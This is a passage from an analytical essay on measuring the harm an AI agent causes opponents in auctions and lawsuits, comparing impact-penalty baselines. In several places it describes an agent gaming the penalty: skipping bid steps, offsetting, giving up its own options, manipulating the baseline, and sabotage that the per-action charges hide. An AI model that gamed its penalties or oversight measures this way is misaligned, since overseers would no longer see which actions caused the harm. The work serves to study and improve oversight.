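An invented auction shows how much the rival's measured loss depends on the rollouts. Bids rise in steps of 10. The rival values the item at 80 and opens at 10. The principal's agent bids 20, and they take turns until the agent bids 80. The rival would now have to bid 90, so it stops. If the agent had stayed out, the rival would have bought the item for 10 and gained 70.

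With rollouts, the charge for each bid comes from comparing the rival's gain if the agent stops just before the bid with the rival's gain if the agent stops just after. For example, if the agent bids 20 and then stops, the rival wins at 30 and gains 50. The last column is calculated without rollouts, with the rival's gain set to zero whenever the agent leads.

| Agent's bid | Rival's gain if the agent stops before bidding | Rival's gain if the agent stops after bidding | Charge with rollouts | Charge by who leads |
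|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 40 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 70 | 160 |

The rollout charges add up to 70, as they should. The other charges add up to 160, more than twice what the rival could have gained. When the rival retakes the lead at 30, 50 and 70, it recovers prospective gains of 50, 30 and 10, which total 90. The charges don't credit the agent for these recoveries because the rival made them itself.

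The inflated total could change how the agent bids. If the rules allow a bidder to skip steps, an agent that opens with 80 has a total of 70 under either method. Opening this way would cut the agent's penalty by more than half, but the rival would be no better off.

Lindner and colleagues object to rollouts in which the agent stops acting, because such a rollout can't include the landing of a jump the agent is considering. They suggest using a different policy for the rollout after the action, such as the agent's actual policy, and keeping inaction for the baseline. In the auction, this gives 160 again. An agent that will keep bidding until it wins leaves the rival with 0 after every bid, and the comparison values are still 70, 50, 30 and 10. The terms no longer cancel, because the value after one bid differs from the comparison value for the next.

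The objection is still sound. Suppose the agent cuts the rival's internet connection just after the opening bid, then bids 20 and wins. In the rollout after the sabotage, the agent makes no bid, so the rival wins at 10 and the charge for cutting the connection is 0. The charge for the bid of 20 is 70. The total is right, but a report that listed the charges by action would show the sabotage as harmless and an ordinary bid as the cause of the whole loss.

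Lawsuits have the same problem. A court may dismiss a claim that the claimant files and then neglects, so the charge for filing it is close to zero. Most of the loss is charged to the later steps that get the claim to where it would succeed even if the agent stopped. An overseer should not rely on these charges to work out which of the agent's actions did the damage.

### When the agent is already ahead

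At the start of the auction, the rival wins if the agent does nothing, but once the agent has bid 80, doing nothing lets the agent win. The rival's loss is now the default, and the agent gets no further penalty for preserving it. If a second agent takes over at this point, or an overseer looks only at the final stage, the measured loss is zero.

This causes trouble when the default is harmful and the agent could still prevent the harm. In Krakovna's example, an agent has to drive along a straight road. Once it accelerates, it keeps moving at constant speed if it does nothing. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The rollout at the start predicts the collision, so the agent gets a penalty for accelerating, whether or not it later stops. At the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the default and brings no new penalty, while braking departs from the default and may well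 bring one.

The 2020 paper makes the same point with the example of the agent that opens the front door to go shopping and lets in a wind that will break a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline already includes a broken vase and the agent has no incentive to close the door.

A freezing order works like the open door. Suppose an order on the opponent's bank account costs the opponent 2 a month and lasts 12 months unless the agent asks the court to lift it. The charge on the day the court grants the order is 24. After three months the principal no longer needs it, and lifting it would save the opponent 2 × 9 = 18. The total charge depends on how the designer counts:

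| | Agent leaves the order in place | Agent lifts it after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's actual loss | 24 | 6 |
| Signed charges | 24 | 24 − 18 = 6 |
| Only losses count | 24 | 24 |
| Absolute values | 24 | 24 + 18 = 42 |

If the penalty counts only the opponent's losses, the agent gets nothing for lifting the order and will leave it in place if asking the court takes any effort. If the penalty uses absolute values, it counts the opponent's gains too, so the agent does better by leaving the order in place even when asking takes no effort. Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues used these two kinds of penalty in their experiments.

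Signed charges give the agent a reason to lift the order, as the summation result implies, since the inaction baseline also gives it one. But the credit for lifting the order also makes offsetting possible again. An agent that got its reward on the day of the verdict could then recover its penalty by releasing the opponent from the judgment. The stepwise baseline therefore prevents offsetting only if the agent gets no credit for undoing harm, and without that credit it has no incentive to undo the harm it caused.

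An experiment in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* shows how passive such an agent can become. In one of its grid worlds, a person was trapped in a vat that stood in the agent's way. Agents rewarded only for reaching their goal smashed the vat to take the shortcut, and so freed the person in 98.7% of the last 100 training episodes. Adding a stepwise penalty for side effects reduced the figure to 0.3%, and adding a reward for empathy as well raised it to 99.8%. The person was in the vat from the start, whereas a freezing order is the agent's own doing. The stepwise baseline doesn't distinguish between the two, because both are already part of the default when the agent decides whether to help.

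### An incentive to give up options

Stuart Armstrong separately objected that an agent with this kind of penalty may want to restrict its own future choices, a problem known as dynamic inconsistency. In his example, a robot in a grid is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalized for any change in how soon it could reach a red one. The direct route to the blue button takes the robot nearer to the red one and then away again, so the penalties add up. A long detour reduces the penalties but delays the reward.

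The robot can do better if it can block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for a number of turns. It gets one penalty for this, and can then walk straight to the blue button without any more, because its position no longer affects how soon it could reach the red one. The robot had no reason to press the red button anyway, so it gives up moves it would never have made, purely to reduce the penalty.

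In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong shows that the inconsistency comes from measuring the agent's options, not from using a baseline that starts afresh at every step. The value of each state in the example depends on the best the robot could do from there, so the robot can alter its penalty by cutting its own options. Other baselines combined with such a measure have the same fault. If the penalty doesn't involve the agent's options, it is an ordinary function of the previous and current states, and the agent has no reason to restrict itself. Armstrong adds that a lost option can equally well be described as a change in the state of the world, so an agent that is consistent on paper may still put itself in a state where some actions are unavailable.

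The objection has little force against measured loss. W is defined on the assumption that the agent does nothing from now on, so the agent's other options don't affect it. The objection would apply to a penalty on the agent's power over the opponent, meaning the most harm the agent could do if it tried. An agent might lower that penalty by promising never to appeal a case it had no intention of appealing.

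### Proposed remedies

The 2020 paper's remedy is to return to the inaction baseline and reward every state in which the task is complete, which gives the agent a reason both to lift the freezing order and to keep the judgment. Krakovna and colleagues concede that a designer can't list everything an agent should avoid, but they think it reasonable to expect the designer to specify which effects are part of the task, because that is part of saying what the agent should do.

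Lindner and colleagues worry that such a reward may also outweigh other harm. In litigation, for example, an agent that receives a reward of 8.3 for every month its principal holds the judgment has a reason to prevent a successful appeal. A freezing order that leaves the opponent unable to pay its lawyers would help it do so.

If the designer can't change the reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. After the verdict, the judgment would be part of the new baseline, and the agent would gain nothing by giving it up. But a freezing order still in force that day would also be part of it, so the agent would have a reason to lift the order before the verdict but not after.

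Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at a time and its plan is compared with doing nothing throughout that period. The agent then has a reason to undo its own effects within the period, which can be good or bad, and it isn't penalized for effects that appear afterward. Naiff and Goel think this short-term offsetting may often be harmless or even desirable. For a lawsuit, the period would have to include both getting the freezing order and the time when the principal no longer needs it.

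Lindner and colleagues prefer to distinguish the two kinds of offsetting directly, using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. Their proposed baseline stops the agent from interfering with the consequences of reaching its goal but lets it undo everything else. The agent would therefore leave the opponent's payment alone, because it follows from the judgment, but could lift the freezing order, which came before the judgment and does not follow from it. This seems the most promising of the proposals for a lawsuit, which has a definite goal and a fairly clear order of events. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend it to tasks that earn reward throughout, such as selling against a competitor month after month.

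## Comparing with what the principal would have achieved anyway

In the lawsuit example, the opponent's loss attributed to the agent is 75 when measured against inaction, whether calculated all at once or step by step, but only 25 when measured against the usual lawyer. The second comparison uses the otherwise-achieved baseline, which assumes that the principal would pursue the same contest by its ordinary means without this agent.

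For any fixed stake S, let p₀ be the principal's chance of winning by ordinary means and p₁ its chance with the agent. Then

measured loss = (1 − p₀)S − (1 − p₁)S = (p₁ − p₀)S

This loss is p₀S smaller than the loss measured against inaction, which removes some perverse results. For the agent that defended someone against a baseless $10,000 claim, the opponent's loss falls from $9,000 to zero if the defendant's usual lawyer would have won just as often.

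Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm as a shortfall from what would have happened under a default action, and they let whoever asks the question choose the default. To find out whether a medicine is harmful, they would normally compare it with no treatment or a placebo. If a doctor fails to give the treatment that clinical guidelines require, the comparison is with what that treatment would have achieved. The placebo corresponds to the inaction baseline, and the required treatment to the usual lawyer.

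Harm as Richens and colleagues define it counts only the cases in which someone ends up worse off, whereas measured loss is an average in which gains offset losses. Suppose the usual lawyer would have won 50 of every 100 cases, and the agent wins those and half of the rest. Then 25 opponents lose a case they would otherwise have won, and none benefits. If the agent still wins 75 cases but its successes are unrelated to the lawyer's, an average of 37.5 opponents lose a case they would otherwise have won, and 12.5 win one they would otherwise have lost. The measured loss is 25 in both situations, but the harm rises from 25 to 37.5. Nobody can distinguish the two situations using win rates, because nobody sees the same case tried twice.

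### Specifying the ordinary means

"What the principal would have done anyway" is too vague to use in a calculation unless someone specifies which methods the principal would have used, how much it would have spent on them, and as of what date.

What the principal would have done without the agent depends on how much is at stake. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models a person with a legal problem who can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the matter, and who picks the option with the best expected payoff. In an invented example, a lawyer costs $25,000 and wins half the time, while going alone takes time and effort worth $2,000 and wins 10% of the time. An AI agent wins 75% of the time whatever the size of the claim. The example leaves out the opponent's legal costs.

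| Claim | Payoff with a lawyer | Payoff going alone | Ordinary means | Measured loss from the agent | Share of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 8 | Lawyer | 25 | 25% |
| 40 | −5 | 2 | Going alone | 26 | 65% |
| 10 | −20 | −1 | Dropping the matter | 7.5 | 75% |

The agent is equally good in all three cases, but the opponent's loss rises from a quarter of the claim to three quarters. For the smallest claim, the loss is the same as it would be with inaction as the baseline, because the principal would not have sued without the agent.

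The measured loss also depends on the principal's budget. If the principal in the lawsuit example would have bought only 10 units of the lawyer's effort, against the opponent's 25, it would have won 10/35 of the time, or about 29%. The agent's measured loss would then be about 46.

The date matters because the means people ordinarily have change over time. In Zhang and colleagues' model, AI tools for consumers reduce the cost of going alone. If a free chatbot halves that cost in the example above, someone who would have dropped a claim of 15 now files it.

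The best date for the baseline is when the principal hands the task to the agent. If the baseline reflected later changes, the agent could manipulate it. For instance, the agent could persuade the principal to put an expensive law firm on standby. If that firm would have won 70% of the time, the measured loss falls from 25 to 5, although the opponent is no better off. Later changes can also raise the measured loss. A principal that is pleased with its agent may dismiss its usual lawyer, and a baseline set after that would assume that nobody argued the case and put the loss at 75.

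The baseline should keep the principal's choice of means fixed, but not the forecast of how those means would have performed. The death of a witness, for example, would have affected the principal's usual lawyer too.

Lindner and colleagues say that designing a baseline policy from expert knowledge can be slow and is not always feasible. A company that often sues can more easily set a baseline from its own records of who handled its recent cases, what they charged and how often they won. Someone who has never been to court has no such records, so their baseline is closer to a guess.

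### How the opponent responds

So far the opponent has spent 25 whoever it faced. A sensible opponent would adjust its effort, and its legal costs with it. Suppose it chooses its effort y to maximise the amount it expects to keep minus what it spends:

100 · y/(x + y) − y

where x is the principal's effort. One more unit of effort raises the amount it expects to keep by 100x/(x + y)². The opponent goes on adding effort until this falls to 1, the cost of a unit, which gives

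y = √(100x) − x

Substituting this into the first expression shows that the opponent nets (10 − √x)².

| Course of events | Principal's effort (x) | Opponent's effort (y) | Chance that the principal wins | Opponent's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 0 | Almost 0 | 0% | 100 |
| The usual lawyer litigates | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| The AI agent litigates | 75 | 11.6 | 87% | 1.8 |

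The opponent's measured loss is now about 98 against inaction and 23 against the usual lawyer. Compared with facing the usual lawyer, the opponent expects to keep 36.6 less of the stake but saves 13.4 in legal costs, so a report that counted only the stake would put the loss at 37. An overseer should also be careful with case records, since an opponent that barely defends itself may have concluded that fighting this agent was pointless. In the model, an opponent facing an effort of 100 or more doesn't fight at all.

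Help for a weak party instead raises the opponent's effort. Suppose a tenant with x = 1 gets enough help to reach x = 9. The tenant's chance of winning rises from 10% to 30%, and the landlord's best effort rises from 9 to 21. The landlord's net result falls by 32, from 81 to 49, and 12 of that loss is extra legal spending.

Something like this may have happened in Arizona, where researchers offered tenants facing eviction a non-AI website that explained defences and filled in court forms. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025), the website did not improve attendance or case outcomes overall. Hispanic tenants became more likely to receive a writ ordering their removal, and corporate landlords became less likely to drop their cases. The researchers suggest that some tenants did enough to provoke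 their landlords but not enough to win. Although this is conjecture, it is a reason not to assume that an opponent will behave the same way under the baseline as it does against the agent.

### Settlement

Settling avoids most of the legal spending. At a trial against the usual lawyer, the defendant expects to lose 50 of the stake and spend 25, which would leave it 75 worse off than if nobody had sued. Suppose the agent settles for 60 before either side has spent anything. The defendant's measured loss is 60 against the inaction baseline but −15 against the otherwise-achieved baseline, because the defendant is 15 better off than it would have been at that trial.

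The figure of −15 is based on the assumption that the usual lawyer would have gone to trial. If the lawyer would have settled for 50, the defendant lost 10 because of the agent. The principal's ordinary means therefore include their usual approach to settlement, which is easy to leave out of the specification.

A defendant that signs a settlement may still have lost because of the agent, since the agent also changes what happens if talks fail. Suppose the agent's 75 units of effort cost the principal only 25. With the usual lawyer, both sides prefer any settlement between 25 and 75 to a trial. With the agent, the principal expects to net about 62 from a trial and the defendant expects to be about 98 worse off, so the range becomes 62 to 98. If the parties split the difference each time, they settle for 50 with the usual lawyer and about 80 with the agent. The defendant's measured loss is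 about 30, even though the agent never went to court and the defendant was right to sign.

### Arrangements that leave nobody worse off

A much stricter rule would forbid leaving the opponent worse off than the baseline in any single case. A safe Pareto improvement meets this condition for every party. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for players who have representatives play a game for them. By default, each representative plays the game as well as it can. A change to the representatives' instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well as under that default.

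In the main example, two countries want the same desert and each leaves the decision to a commission. If both send an army to claim it, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries can agree to tell their commissions to send only a leader, with no army, but to treat a clash of claims as if each country would still get −3. The commissions' choice has the same structure as before, so they should choose as they would have with armies. But if both claim the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1. All the other results are unchanged, and neither country has to estimate how likely the war was.

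Avoiding such estimates is useful because parties often disagree about them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if each side expects to get its way by default, no ordinary deal will look good to both. Suppose both sides in our example lawsuit think they have an 80% chance of winning. The claimant expects to net 80 − 25 = 55 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose 20 + 25 = 45, so the claimant won't accept as little as the defendant is willing to pay.

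They could still agree to litigate more cheaply. Suppose they tell their agents to decide how much work to do as if it cost the full amount, and then to do only a fifth of it. Under the formula used for the lawsuit, the odds stay the same, since

(x/5) / (x/5 + y/5) = x / (x + y)

If each side would have spent 25, each saves 20, whichever of them was right about its chances. Each would need some way to confirm that the other kept its promise, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) addresses this with commitments that people can verify afterwards. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses another method, renegotiation. The players' programs compute what they would do by default and, if the result would be wasteful, switch to something better for everyone.

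The saving can only come from legal costs, because the stake is fixed and one side's gain from it is the other's loss. In a trial between the usual lawyers, the two sides could together save at most 50.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove a general version of this for a scheme that brings in an outside bettor. In a game of Chicken, for example, the players' payoffs might add up to 6 unless both dare, in which case they add up to −18. The players settle the game symbolically, such as by writing their moves on paper, and then always carry out a result worth 6. They make payments so that each ends up with what the symbolic result would have brought. If both wrote "dare", the remaining 24 goes to the bettor. If each player dares one time in six, the right to that money is worth 24/36, or two thirds. The bettor pays for this right in advance, and the players share the price. The scheme fails only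 if every result the players might reach by default has the same total and no other result has a higher one. A lawsuit with no legal costs would meet both conditions.

The parties must also agree on how to divide whatever they save. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested various schemes on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments between players made improvements more common, but also tended to make it harder to agree on one.

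Safe Pareto improvements don't protect an opponent from the loss of facing an AI agent instead of the usual lawyer, because their default is that the same representatives compete as well as they can. If the agent would have won 87% of the time, the cheaper procedure leaves its chance at 87%. Making the usual lawyer the default would remove that loss, but would also make the rule unworkable for a fixed stake. The agent could never win a case that the lawyer would have lost, because saving 25 in costs can't make up for the opponent's loss of 100.

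### Principals who could not have afforded a lawyer

The main objection to the otherwise-achieved baseline is that it favours principals who were already powerful. A wealthy company's usual law firm might win 75% of the company's cases. If the company's AI agent also wins 75%, the opponents' measured loss is zero, however hard the agent presses them.

For someone without a lawyer, the baseline is close to certain defeat. According to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, plaintiffs who represented themselves in US federal courts lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017. Some of them had weak cases that a lawyer would also have lost, but suppose that a particular claimant would have had a 4% chance of winning without the agent. If the agent raises that chance to 75%, the opponent's measured loss is 71, almost the same as under the inaction baseline.

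The figures matter most when someone uses them to limit the agent. If a regulator caps the measured loss at 50, the poor claimant's agent may win at most 54% of the time, while the wealthy company's agent could win every case with a measured loss of only 25. The cap would preserve the company's existing advantage and restrict AI most tightly for those with the most to gain from it.

One reply is to use the same baseline for everybody, namely the result with competent representation. Richens and colleagues do something similar when they judge a negligent doctor against standard care, whatever that doctor would otherwise have done. If a competent lawyer would win half the time, the losses become equal:

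| Principal | Inaction | What this principal would have achieved | A competent lawyer for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy company | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Claimant without a lawyer | 75 | 71 | 25 |

This seems the better choice for a rule, but the figure no longer describes what would have happened without the agent. The poor claimant's opponent is 71 worse off because of the agent, and a report of 25 leaves out the other 46. Leaving it out depends on the judgment that nobody should profit from an adversary's lack of a lawyer, which people may reject. Somebody also has to decide how good a competent lawyer is, and a high standard makes the loss caused by any agent look smaller.

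The standard may also describe help that hardly anyone receives. Kansas City gives tenants a right to a lawyer in eviction cases, but Wang, McMurtry and Han (2026) report in *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program* that legal service providers still have too few staff to meet demand.

### How much AI has helped people without lawyers

The jump from 4% to 75% is invented, and no change in the court data so far is nearly as large. The clearest change is in how many people sue. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that, excluding prisoners' cases, the share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party rose from a long-run average of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

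They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rise, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises the paper on that point. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, provide somewhat stronger evidence. Across 89 federal districts, they compared the trend with the one in petitions from prisoners, who presumably have less access to AI. Self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points more, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends.

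Results in court have changed much less. Shah and Levy looked at self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Settlements rose from roughly 20% of these cases to 23%, dismissals by a judge rose from about 60% to 63%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Clear losses fell from 19% to 13%.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) used features of the text to flag individual complaints that AI had probably helped to write, and compared them with the rest. Among complaints that people wrote freely instead of on a court form, the flagged ones cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of clear judgments on flagged complaints and 8.4% on the others, but the flagged group had only 47 such judgments, so this difference could easily be chance.

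This doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that easier drafting may bring in weaker claims, and that a chatbot that agrees with its user may make a poor claim look strong. The otherwise-achieved baseline is what the same person would have done without AI, and many of these people might not have sued at all. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others.

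When the alternative was no lawsuit, the opponent's loss may consist mostly of legal costs. Suppose someone uses AI to file a claim for 40 that they would otherwise have dropped. They have a 5% chance of winning, and the defendant spends 10 on its defence. The defendant's measured loss is then 12, of which 2 is the expected payout (5% of 40) and 10 is legal costs. Defendants have begun to notice such costs. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, describes self-represented plaintiffs with AI as a costly new opponent for large law firms, and cites one firm's count of a 49% rise in self-represented employment suits in a year.

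The best estimate of a gain from AI comes from outside the courts. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied 1,134,512 complaints about financial companies to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Using a language model raised the chance of favourable relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9. They used an instrumental variable to separate the model's effect from differences between people who used one and people who didn't, which was important because they found signs that people with poorer prospects were more likely to use one.

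Their estimate is close to p₁ − p₀ in the formula for measured loss. If we suppose that relief is worth $500, a complaint written with a language model would cost the company $34.50 more on average than the same complaint written without one. However, a complaint form is much simpler than a lawsuit, and the complainant doesn't have to answer motions or question witnesses.

Better evidence from courts is coming. Stanford University (2026) says its researchers will work with the Los Angeles court to test clearer information, better technology and better access to legal help in eviction and other common civil cases. Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, have registered a randomised trial with tenants facing eviction there, and will record how many respond to the suit, lose by default, find a lawyer or receive an eviction writ. Randomised comparisons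 of stronger and weaker agents can address the same question more directly.

### When an equal agent is the ordinary means

As AI agents become common, the baseline of what the principal would have achieved anyway will include their use. If the principal would otherwise have used another agent that also wins 75% of the time, the measured loss is zero, even though the opponent still loses 75% of the time. Two companies that sell equally good agents could both truthfully report that their product causes opponents no loss by this measure, because each company's customers would otherwise have bought the other's agent.

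Philosophers call this the problem of preemption. In the version that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them, so Bob is no worse off because of Alice. Their solution is to hold Eve's actual conduct fixed. Eve stole nothing, so Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice had left them alone. Holding the rival agent's conduct fixed in the same way removes it from the comparison. If no lawyer takes its place, the baseline is again inaction and the loss is 75.

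Gradual improvement has a similar effect. Suppose a company starts with a lawyer who wins 50% of its cases and then uses a series of agents that win 60%, 70% and 75%. If each new delegation resets the baseline, the opponents' measured losses are 10, 10 and 5 percentage points, and a cap of 15 would never apply. Measured from the original lawyer, the loss has reached 25 points. A regulator who wants to follow the whole change has to measure every agent from the same early date.

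That stage is probably some way off for difficult legal work, though it could come much sooner for simple disputes. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test of long legal tasks in which the best model fully passed only about a quarter of them.

A loss of zero is more meaningful when the opponent has an equally capable agent. Suppose AI cuts the price of effort to a third for both sides in the lawsuit example. Each still spends 25, which now buys 75 units of effort, and each still wins half the time. The opponent nets 25, as it did when both sides used ordinary lawyers, so the measured loss is zero even against the old baseline.

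But the court now receives three times as much legal work. Shah and Levy found a similar but smaller increase. By the second quarter of 2025, docket entries in the first 180 days of a case were 38% above their earlier average in self-represented cases and 23% above it in cases where the parties had lawyers. Measuring only the opponent's loss leaves out the time judges must spend on these filings.

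## Comparing with fair play and with what the opponent is owed

Using either inaction or the usual lawyer as the baseline doesn't distinguish fair wins from unfair ones. If the agent in the lawsuit example wins more often by forging a contract, the opponent's loss goes up by just as much as if the agent had won as often by finding a better argument.

The fair-play baseline compares the agent's conduct with hard but permitted competition, and the entitlement baseline compares the opponent's result with what the opponent had a right to. Both rest on the old idea that people can lose a contest and have no grounds for complaint.

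### Losing without being wronged

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's loss. He held that the losers have no right to be spared this loss, and that society should step in only when the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

*Competition Wrongs* (Cornell, 2020) discusses two philosophers who use rights to explain why a competitor can harm a rival without wronging them. Ronald Dworkin compares people to swimmers in separate lanes, each free to swim without worrying that someone else must lose. Arthur Ripstein points out that a firm with a better mousetrap harms its rivals by taking their customers but doesn't wrong them, because they have no right to those customers. On both accounts, a wrong requires someone to violate another person's rights, or in Dworkin's image, to cross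 into another person's lane.

Cornell agrees that fair losers have no complaint, but he denies that every wrong violates a right. In one of his cases, from the 1970s, a property broker called the Lehigh Corporation paid for prospective buyers to visit its properties. Leroy Azar, a former employee, followed its customers and persuaded them to cancel their contracts and buy from him. Federal law allowed buyers to cancel within three days, so Lehigh had no right to keep these sales. A Florida court still held that Azar had unlawfully interfered with Lehigh's business.

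Cornell looks for a right that could explain such rulings and finds none that fits. If Lehigh owned its customers, it could forbid anyone to approach them, which is far too strong. A right that competitors follow the rules comes closer, but it is too broad, because a firm has no grounds for complaint if its rival's misleading advertisements ruin only the rival. The right is also too narrow, because people outside the competition can be victims. For example, the US Supreme Court allowed Static Control to sue Lexmark for allegedly misleading customers about refurbished Lexmark printer cartridges, although Static Control sold parts to the refurbishers and did not compete directly with Lexmark.

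Cornell's own explanation starts from the purpose of competition. Boxers may ignore each other's interests during a match because a match in which they helped each other would be pointless, and firms may do the same because the public gains from their rivalry. This permission covers only conduct that serves the competition's purpose, so Cornell thinks a competitor is wronged when it suffers a loss because someone competed in a way that defeats that purpose.

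This disagreement affects the choice of baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 buyers sign with Lehigh, 20 would have cancelled anyway, and Azar persuades another 30 to cancel. Lehigh lost 30 sales measured against fair play, but none measured against its entitlement, because it had no right to a sale that the buyer could still cancel. If Cornell is right, the entitlement baseline misses some wrongs.

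The harm to someone who loses fairly is still real. Drissen and Engelen (2025), in *Putting Yourself on the Line*, argue that competitions for jobs, grants and university places predictably harm participants even when they are fair. The harms they describe are emotional harm, the time and opportunities people give up to compete, and the estrangement that comes from having to defeat one another. They do not object to losers going without the prize, since a lottery for a scarce good would also leave people without it. They treat the harms of competing as reasons against holding a competition, though its benefits may outweigh them.

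They compare a competition with some other way of distributing the same good. These harms cancel out when the baseline is fair play, because a fair contest has them too. By this measure, a defendant who spends a year worrying about an honestly conducted lawsuit has a loss of zero.

### Removing only the foul play

For a fixed stake S, let p be the principal's actual chance of winning and f its chance had the agent competed as hard as the rules allow and no harder. Under the fair-play baseline,

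measured loss = (1 − f)S − (1 − p)S = (p − f)S

In the lawsuit over 100, the agent wins 75% of the time by honest work. Suppose a forged contract raises this to 90%, leaving the opponent with an expected 10.

| Baseline | What the opponent would expect to keep | What it expects to keep now | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| The usual lawyer | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Fair play | 25 | 10 | 15 |

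The loss of 90, measured against inaction, has three parts. The usual lawyer would have been expected to win 50, the agent's better but honest work adds 25, and the forgery adds 15. Only the 15 from the forgery counts as a loss under the fair-play baseline.

The 15 is an average over many cases. If the forgery never makes the agent lose a case it would otherwise have won, then 75 of every 90 victories would have happened anyway. An opponent who loses and later discovers the forgery therefore has a one-in-six chance of having lost because of it. If opponents had to prove that the forgery probably decided their own case, none of them could, even though they would lose 15 stakes in total because of it over 100 cases in which it was used.

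Foul play can also backfire. If the court notices the forgery and the agent's chance falls to 40%, the measured loss is 40 − 75 = −35, and the opponent is better off than in a fair contest. This matches Cornell's view that a competitor's complaint is about the loss a violation caused, not the violation itself. But forging evidence is also an offence against the court. An overseer needs to know that the agent did it, and the measured loss alone would not show this.

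The baseline must also specify what replaces the foul play. Suppose the agent spent 15 of its 75 units of effort on the forgery. If the baseline simply removes that work, the agent supplies 60 units against the opponent's 25 and wins 60/85 of the time, or about 71%, so the opponent's measured loss is about 19. If the baseline assumes the agent spends those 15 units on honest work, the agent wins 75% of the time and the loss is 15. The definition requires the second calculation, because an agent competing as hard as the rules allow would not leave effort unused.

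In the auction described earlier, the agent cut the rival's internet connection and bought the item for 60 instead of 80. The agent would have won a fair auction anyway, so the rival's measured loss against fair play is zero. The rival still has a complaint about its internet connection, but only the seller lost money. If the principal had valued the item at 70 instead of 100, the rival, which valued it at 80, would have won fairly at 70 and gained 10. The sabotage would then have cost the rival and the seller 10 each.

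### The but-for world in antitrust law

Courts already use something close to this baseline. Under antitrust law, which restricts how firms may compete, a firm harmed by a rival's violation can sue for damages. To calculate the damages, economists estimate what the firm would have earned in the "but-for world", the market as it would have been without the violation. In that market, the offender still competes, but lawfully.

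Suppose a firm would earn 100 if the offender had never entered the market and 60 if the offender competed lawfully. It actually earns 35, because the offender also pressured suppliers into refusing to deal with the firm. The loss that counts is 60 − 35 = 25. The other 40 comes from ordinary competition, and the firm has no claim to it. The firm has an interest in blaming the violation for as much of the total loss of 65 as it can.

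US antitrust law then triples the damages, to 75 in this example. Cornell points out that the award still depends on the injury to the firm that sues, which may be quite different from the harm to the public.

The opponent's loss may also be quite different from what the offender gained. Cornell uses the example of POM, a pomegranate juice maker that complained about the labelling of a pomegranate-flavoured juice sold under Coca-Cola's Minute Maid brand. He imagines that some shoppers, confused by the two products, buy neither. POM loses their business, but Minute Maid gains nothing from them. A measure of POM's loss would include those lost sales, whereas a penalty based on the principal's unfair gains would not.

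### What the opponent had a right to

An honest agent can still win a case it ought to lose, and the entitlement baseline counts that win as a loss to the opponent.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, provide a formal version. They give each outcome o a utility u(o) between 0 and 1, which represents how good it is for the person affected, and add a default utility d, the level with which to compare the actual outcome. An action x that led to outcome o harms the person if two conditions hold:

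- H1: u(o) < d. The person ends up below the default.
- H2: there is an alternative action x′ and an outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′). The action is responsible for the person getting this outcome and not a better one.

The harm is strict if a further condition holds:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have followed from x′. The alternative would not have turned out worse.

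The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ because the test for causation allows some other facts to stay as they actually were. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob. If we hold fixed the fact that Bob's car never hit the stationary one, he would have been unhurt without the swerve, so H2 holds. But if the car had really gone straight on, it would have crashed and injured him more severely, so H3 fails, which means the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him.

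The entitlement baseline sets the default at what the opponent had a right to. In money, with E for that amount,

measured loss = E − V(actual)

If the opponent owes the 100 in dispute, it has no right to keep any of it, so E is 0 and the opponent loses nothing by this measure when it pays in full. If the claim is false, E is 100, and an opponent who has to pay in full loses 100.

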